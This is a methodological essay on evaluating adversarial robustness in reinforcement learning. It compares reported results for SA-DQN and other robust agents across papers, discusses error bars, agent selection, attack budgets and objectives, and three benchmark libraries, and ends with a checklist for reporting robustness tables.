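| Paper | SA-DQN, natural reward | SA-DQN, ten-step PGD | SA-DQN, ACR | Undefended DQN, natural reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 0.475 | 45,534 |
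| Oikarinen and colleagues | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0.602 | 43,390 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 46,372 | 44,960 | 0.819 | 41,492 |

SA-DQN's natural reward varies by about 4% across the papers, and its reward under PGD varies by less than 2%. The action certification rate (ACR) varies far more, from fewer than half of the steps certified in the first paper to more than four fifths in the last.

The later groups may have tested the original SA-DQN agents or trained new ones. Oikarinen and colleagues left out some results for RS-DQN because its code and models were unavailable, which implies that they had the code and models for SA-DQN. Li and colleagues say they trained every baseline for 4.5 million steps from the released DQN agent, but in a later extension they describe the SA-DQN agents as released models.

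The results suggest that the papers reused the same trained agents. In Freeway, the SA-DQN agent earned exactly 30.0 in all three papers, with and without an attack, although an undefended agent earns about 34. Separately trained agents could easily differ in RoadRunner at 3/255, but Oikarinen and colleagues measured 20,170 and Liang and colleagues 20,678. Sun and colleagues attacked the released RoadRunner agent and measured a natural reward of 46,440, very close to the figure in the 2024 paper.

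If the agent is the same, the tests must differ. Chance is an unlikely cause, because the ACR averages over thousands of steps. The rate depends on the method that computes the bounds and may also depend on the episodes. Zhang and colleagues counted certified steps in episodes without an attack, whereas Li and colleagues describe counting them under attack. If the agents are different, variation between training runs could explain the difference, since two CAR-DQN agents trained by one group had rates of 0.760 and 0.947 in this game. In either case, ACRs from different papers are not comparable.

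The last column matters more for measuring how robust training affects natural reward. Both later groups started their own robust training from the DQN agent that Zhang and colleagues released, so their undefended rows probably show that agent. Its average fell from 45,534 to 43,390 and then to 41,492. Relative to these averages, SA-DQN's natural reward was 2% lower in the first paper, 6% higher in the second and 12% higher in the third, even though each agent's weights may have been the same in all three.

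### Standard deviations and standard errors

The "±" after SA-DQN's natural reward is 7,367 in the 2020 paper, 1,380 in the RADIAL paper and 882 in the CAR-DQN paper, but these figures measure different things. The 2020 paper reports the standard deviation, which describes how far a typical episode's score lies from the average. The later two report the standard error, over 20 and 50 episodes respectively, which describes how far the average itself is likely to be off. The eightfold difference between the first and last figures therefore doesn't show that the 2020 agent was more erratic than the 2024 one.

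Dividing the 2020 figure of 7,367 by √50, for its 50 episodes, gives a standard error of about 1,042, close to the other two. The highest and lowest natural rewards for SA-DQN differ by 1,734 points, with a standard error of about 1,370, so chance alone could explain the gap. The undefended agent's averages differ by 4,042 points, three times the standard error of that difference. Something other than chance probably caused this gap, perhaps a change in the game software or the starting positions.

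Neither kind of error bar covers variation between training runs, because all the episodes in a table row use the same network weights. Training a second agent with the same method means new random weights, different exploration and different training batches, so the second agent may play quite differently. Suppose half of the agents a method produces score 45,000 and the other half 30,000. A group that trains one agent and tests it for 10,000 episodes will report one of those numbers with a tiny standard error, and the next group may report the other.

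The word "runs" can make this distinction unclear. Oikarinen and colleagues report the "mean reward of 20 runs" for their Atari agents, meaning 20 test runs.

Researchers who work with simulated robots have gone further, training 11 or more agents per method and usually reporting the one with median robustness. With 17 agents, the median is the ninth best, so one lucky or failed run makes little difference. But a median doesn't show how widely the agents vary, so tables would also need a range or quartiles. The agent with median robustness may also have an unusually high or low natural reward, so its reward doesn't reliably show how much natural reward a method typically loses.

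### Choices made before the test

An environment wrapper is the code between a game and the agent. It crops and shrinks the image, sets how many frames pass between actions and may clip the rewards used in training. Li and colleagues rewrote WocaR-DQN because its official code used a different wrapper from the one used for SA-DQN and RADIAL. Their version earned 1,315 in BankHeist, while the original paper reports 1,220. Training length may also have contributed to the difference.

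Starting every method from one pretrained agent removes some variation. Oikarinen and colleagues did this so that any difference in performance would come from the robust training. But every result then depends on that one network, and a method that does well from it may do worse from another.

Training length affects even comparisons within one paper. On Hopper and Walker2d, Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL-PPO for about 4.1 million steps, while the original SA-PPO agents were trained for about 2 million. It may be reasonable to train a method for longer if it needs more steps, but the table should then also include results for the older method trained for the same number.

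The rule for choosing which agent to report can add hundreds of points to the reported reward. Suppose a group trains 17 agents whose rewards under attack follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500. On average, the best agent will score about 900 points above the mean, while the median agent will be close to it. The best-agent results of Andam and colleagues could therefore differ this much from the median results of Li and colleagues even if their methods were equally good. If a group picks its best agent using the same attack that appears in the table, some of that agent's advantage is luck against that attack.

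The number and size of the attack steps matter too, as the RS-DQN and MinBest results showed.

Changing the test budget can reverse the ranking of agents. Oikarinen and colleagues attacked three HalfCheetah agents with maximal action difference (MAD). The robust agents had trained at a budget of 0.15.

| Agent | No attack | 0.0375 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,566 | 5,518 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
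| SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,169 | 4,179 | 4,173 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 4,630 | 4,480 | 4,009 |

The undefended agent is the best of the three at 0.075 but by far the worst at 0.15, so two tables that each reported only one of these columns would support opposite conclusions. Training budgets also differ between papers. For Walker2d, Oikarinen and colleagues trained at 0.075, while Zhang and colleagues had used 0.05.

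### Three libraries

A shared library can settle many of these choices in advance. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, June 2026) combines attacks with filters that clean up the observation before the agent sees it. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) puts existing robust training methods behind a common interface and tests them on many kinds of disturbance. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) tests agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how the situation will develop and lets the agent practise on imagined sequences.

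| | RoAd-RL | RobustRLlib | ARB4WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) and highway driving | Robot movement, manipulation, navigation and driving, plus a humanoid and a camera-guided robot | 20 camera-based control tasks from MetaWorld and the DeepMind Control Suite |
| Agents | DQN, PPO and SAC | 17 robust methods and 6 standard ones | Four variants of Dreamer |
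| Observation attacks | FGSM, ten-step PGD and JSMA | Random noise and MAD | Five attack objectives, each with one step and with ten |
| Defences | Seven filters at test time | Robust training | JPEG compression, median filter and added noise |
| Tests behind each number | 3 test seeds × 40 episodes at each budget | 5 trained agents × 20 episodes in the main tests | 20 test runs |
| Atari protocol | No | No | No |
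| Certified bounds | No, planned | No | No |

SAC (soft actor-critic) is a training algorithm for continuous actions, and JSMA is an attack that changes only the few inputs with the most influence. The three seeds in RoAd-RL determine how the test episodes unfold rather than producing three trained agents, so its results, like the Atari tables, don't measure variation between training runs. RobustRLlib measures that variation with five agents per method.

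### Dividing by the agent's own reward

RoAd-RL and ARB4WM both summarise average reward over a range of budgets with one number. Both take the area under the curve of average reward against budget and divide it by a reference area. An agent that loses no reward would score 1, and one whose reward falls in a straight line to zero at the largest budget would score 0.5. RoAd-RL uses budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. These are unevenly spaced, so the interval from 0.025 to 0.05 covers half the range and has the most influence on the score.

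RoAd-RL scores an agent's reward under attack relative to the same agent's reward without an attack, which can make a weak agent look robust. The PPO agent for LunarLander had learned little, yet it scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under the three attacks. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön warn against reading this as robustness, since the perturbations probably acted as random noise that happened to help a poor policy.

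The PPO agent for highway driving scored 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and filter in the published table, including those with no filter. The other highway agents' scores changed with the filter, so this agent may hardly use its observations.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing by a fixed constant, which is 1,000 for the DeepMind tasks and a 100% success rate for MetaWorld. Chen and colleagues also use fixed reference points. On Hopper, they set a random policy's reward of −20 to 0 and an expert's reward of 3,234 to 100, so a weak agent gets a low score whether or not an attack makes it worse.

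An average score can make an agent look more robust than it is, and a method with the highest average can still fail completely against one attack. In the ARB4WM results, the most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, has an average score of 0.452 on the DeepMind tasks, but that includes a score of 0.819 on a test with random noise. It averaged 0.379 across the five real attacks and scored 0.350 under the strongest. RobustRLlib's main scores are also averages, taken over many disturbances, whereas most of the robot tables in earlier papers give the lowest reward across several attacks.

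### Which attacks did most damage

In RoAd-RL, the one-step attack did more harm to the LunarLander DQN agent than ten steps of PGD, with a score of 0.793 against 0.848. PGD's small steps may again be the reason. For the SAC agent, PGD was much stronger, with a score of 0.590 against 0.967 for the one-step attack. Results for one attack therefore can't replace results for the other. The DQN and SAC scores are not comparable, because the library measures the attack budget differently for each agent.

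ARB4WM gives the clearest evidence that one attack objective is not enough. Its five objectives are:

- Policy divergence changes the action probabilities as much as possible, as MAD does.
- Policy entropy makes the agent's choice of action more random.
- Value suppression lowers the agent's estimate of future reward.
- Latent drift moves the agent's internal memory away from its normal state.
- Dynamics consistency creates a conflict between what the agent sees and what its world model predicts.

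Zhang, Tan and colleagues recorded which of five attack objectives did the most damage in each of 80 pairs of agent and task. Value suppression was strongest in 32 pairs, policy entropy in 28 and policy divergence in only 12. An evaluation that used only a MAD-style attack, which maximizes policy divergence, would therefore have missed the strongest objective in 85% of pairs.

Timing also mattered, because these agents carry a memory from step to step, so early errors affect later decisions. On four DeepMind tasks, R2-Dreamer scored 0.581 when the attacker perturbed every frame, 0.749 when it perturbed the first half of the episode and 0.808 when it perturbed the second half. Perturbing every fourth frame did little harm (0.937). In 2017, Lin and colleagues had needed no more frames than that for an effective attack, but they chose which frames to perturb.

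The budgets in these timing tests went up to 0.12. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as in the Atari tests, that is about 31 grey levels, so the scores are weak evidence of how the agents would perform at the Atari budget of one grey level.

RobustRLlib has a much milder test of observation attacks. On Hopper, five of its 22 disturbances change the observation. Three are random noise, and two are MAD attacks with budgets of 0.02 and 0.05, well below the 0.075 used to train the library's ATLA agents. The library doesn't test against the learned attackers SA-RL and PA-AD, which were the most damaging in earlier robot experiments.

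### Filters, robust training and attackers who know the defence

Several filters in RoAd-RL did more harm than the attacks. One detects suspicious observations and replaces them with the last clean one. On LunarLander it lowered the DQN agent's score under FGSM from 0.793 to −2.018; scores can be negative because crashes earn negative rewards. Averaging the last three observations worked best there and raised the SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. On the highway task, the attacks did not lower the SAC agent's score when no filter was used, but smoothing cut it to between 0.53 and 0.55. This contradicts Mohan, Kriegl and Schön's conclusion that smoothing does well consistently.

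These results probably overstate how much the filters help, because the attack computes its gradient on the agent alone and ignores the filter that then processes the perturbed observation. An adaptive attacker would include the filter in its calculation. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker and found that JPEG compression and median filtering recovered part of the lost reward against the one that ignored the filters, but much less against the adaptive one. Filtering helped a robot arm slide a plate, where the objects are easy to recognise, but did little for balancing a pole, where blur can hide the pole's exact angle.

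In RobustRLlib's tests, robust training methods beat standard ones at every strength of disturbance, but their lead narrowed from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest as both groups got worse. These tests mostly changed physical properties such as gravity and motor strength, so they provide little evidence about observation attacks. In the separate Hopper tests, ATLA with memory and the smoothness penalty did best against disturbances to observations, and also against disturbances to actions, which it was not designed for. When several disturbances occurred together, even the strongest methods fell below half of their normal score.

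Part of ATLA's lead over PPO may come from longer training. Chen and colleagues trained ATLA for 5 million steps and PPO for 2 million to match the original ATLA experiments, so their comparison has the same main weakness.

None of the libraries can resolve the disagreement over SA-DQN in RoadRunner. RoAd-RL has no robustly trained agents, and among the robust methods in RobustRLlib, only the ATLA family comes from the same line of work as SA-DQN. No group has yet trained several agents with each of SA-DQN, RADIAL, WocaR and CAR-DQN, attacked them all in the same way and computed certified bounds with the same method.

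### What to look for in a table

A reader who wants to judge how robust an agent is, and what that robustness cost, needs at least the following:

- Both natural reward and robust reward, including those of an undefended agent that the same group tested with the same code. Without it, the cost of robustness may reflect a different wrapper or a different starting point.
- The name of each attack, the number and size of its steps, and whether it takes account of the defence. At least one attack should plan ahead.
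- The training budget and the test budget, with the scale of the inputs.
- The number of trained agents and the number of episodes for each, with a statement of whether "±" means a standard deviation or a standard error.
- The rule for choosing the agent in the table, and the attack behind that choice if robustness decided it.
- A curve of reward against budget that runs from zero to well beyond the training budget. The reward should eventually collapse. If it stays level even at budgets large enough to hide the game, either the attack is failing or the agent is ignoring what it sees.
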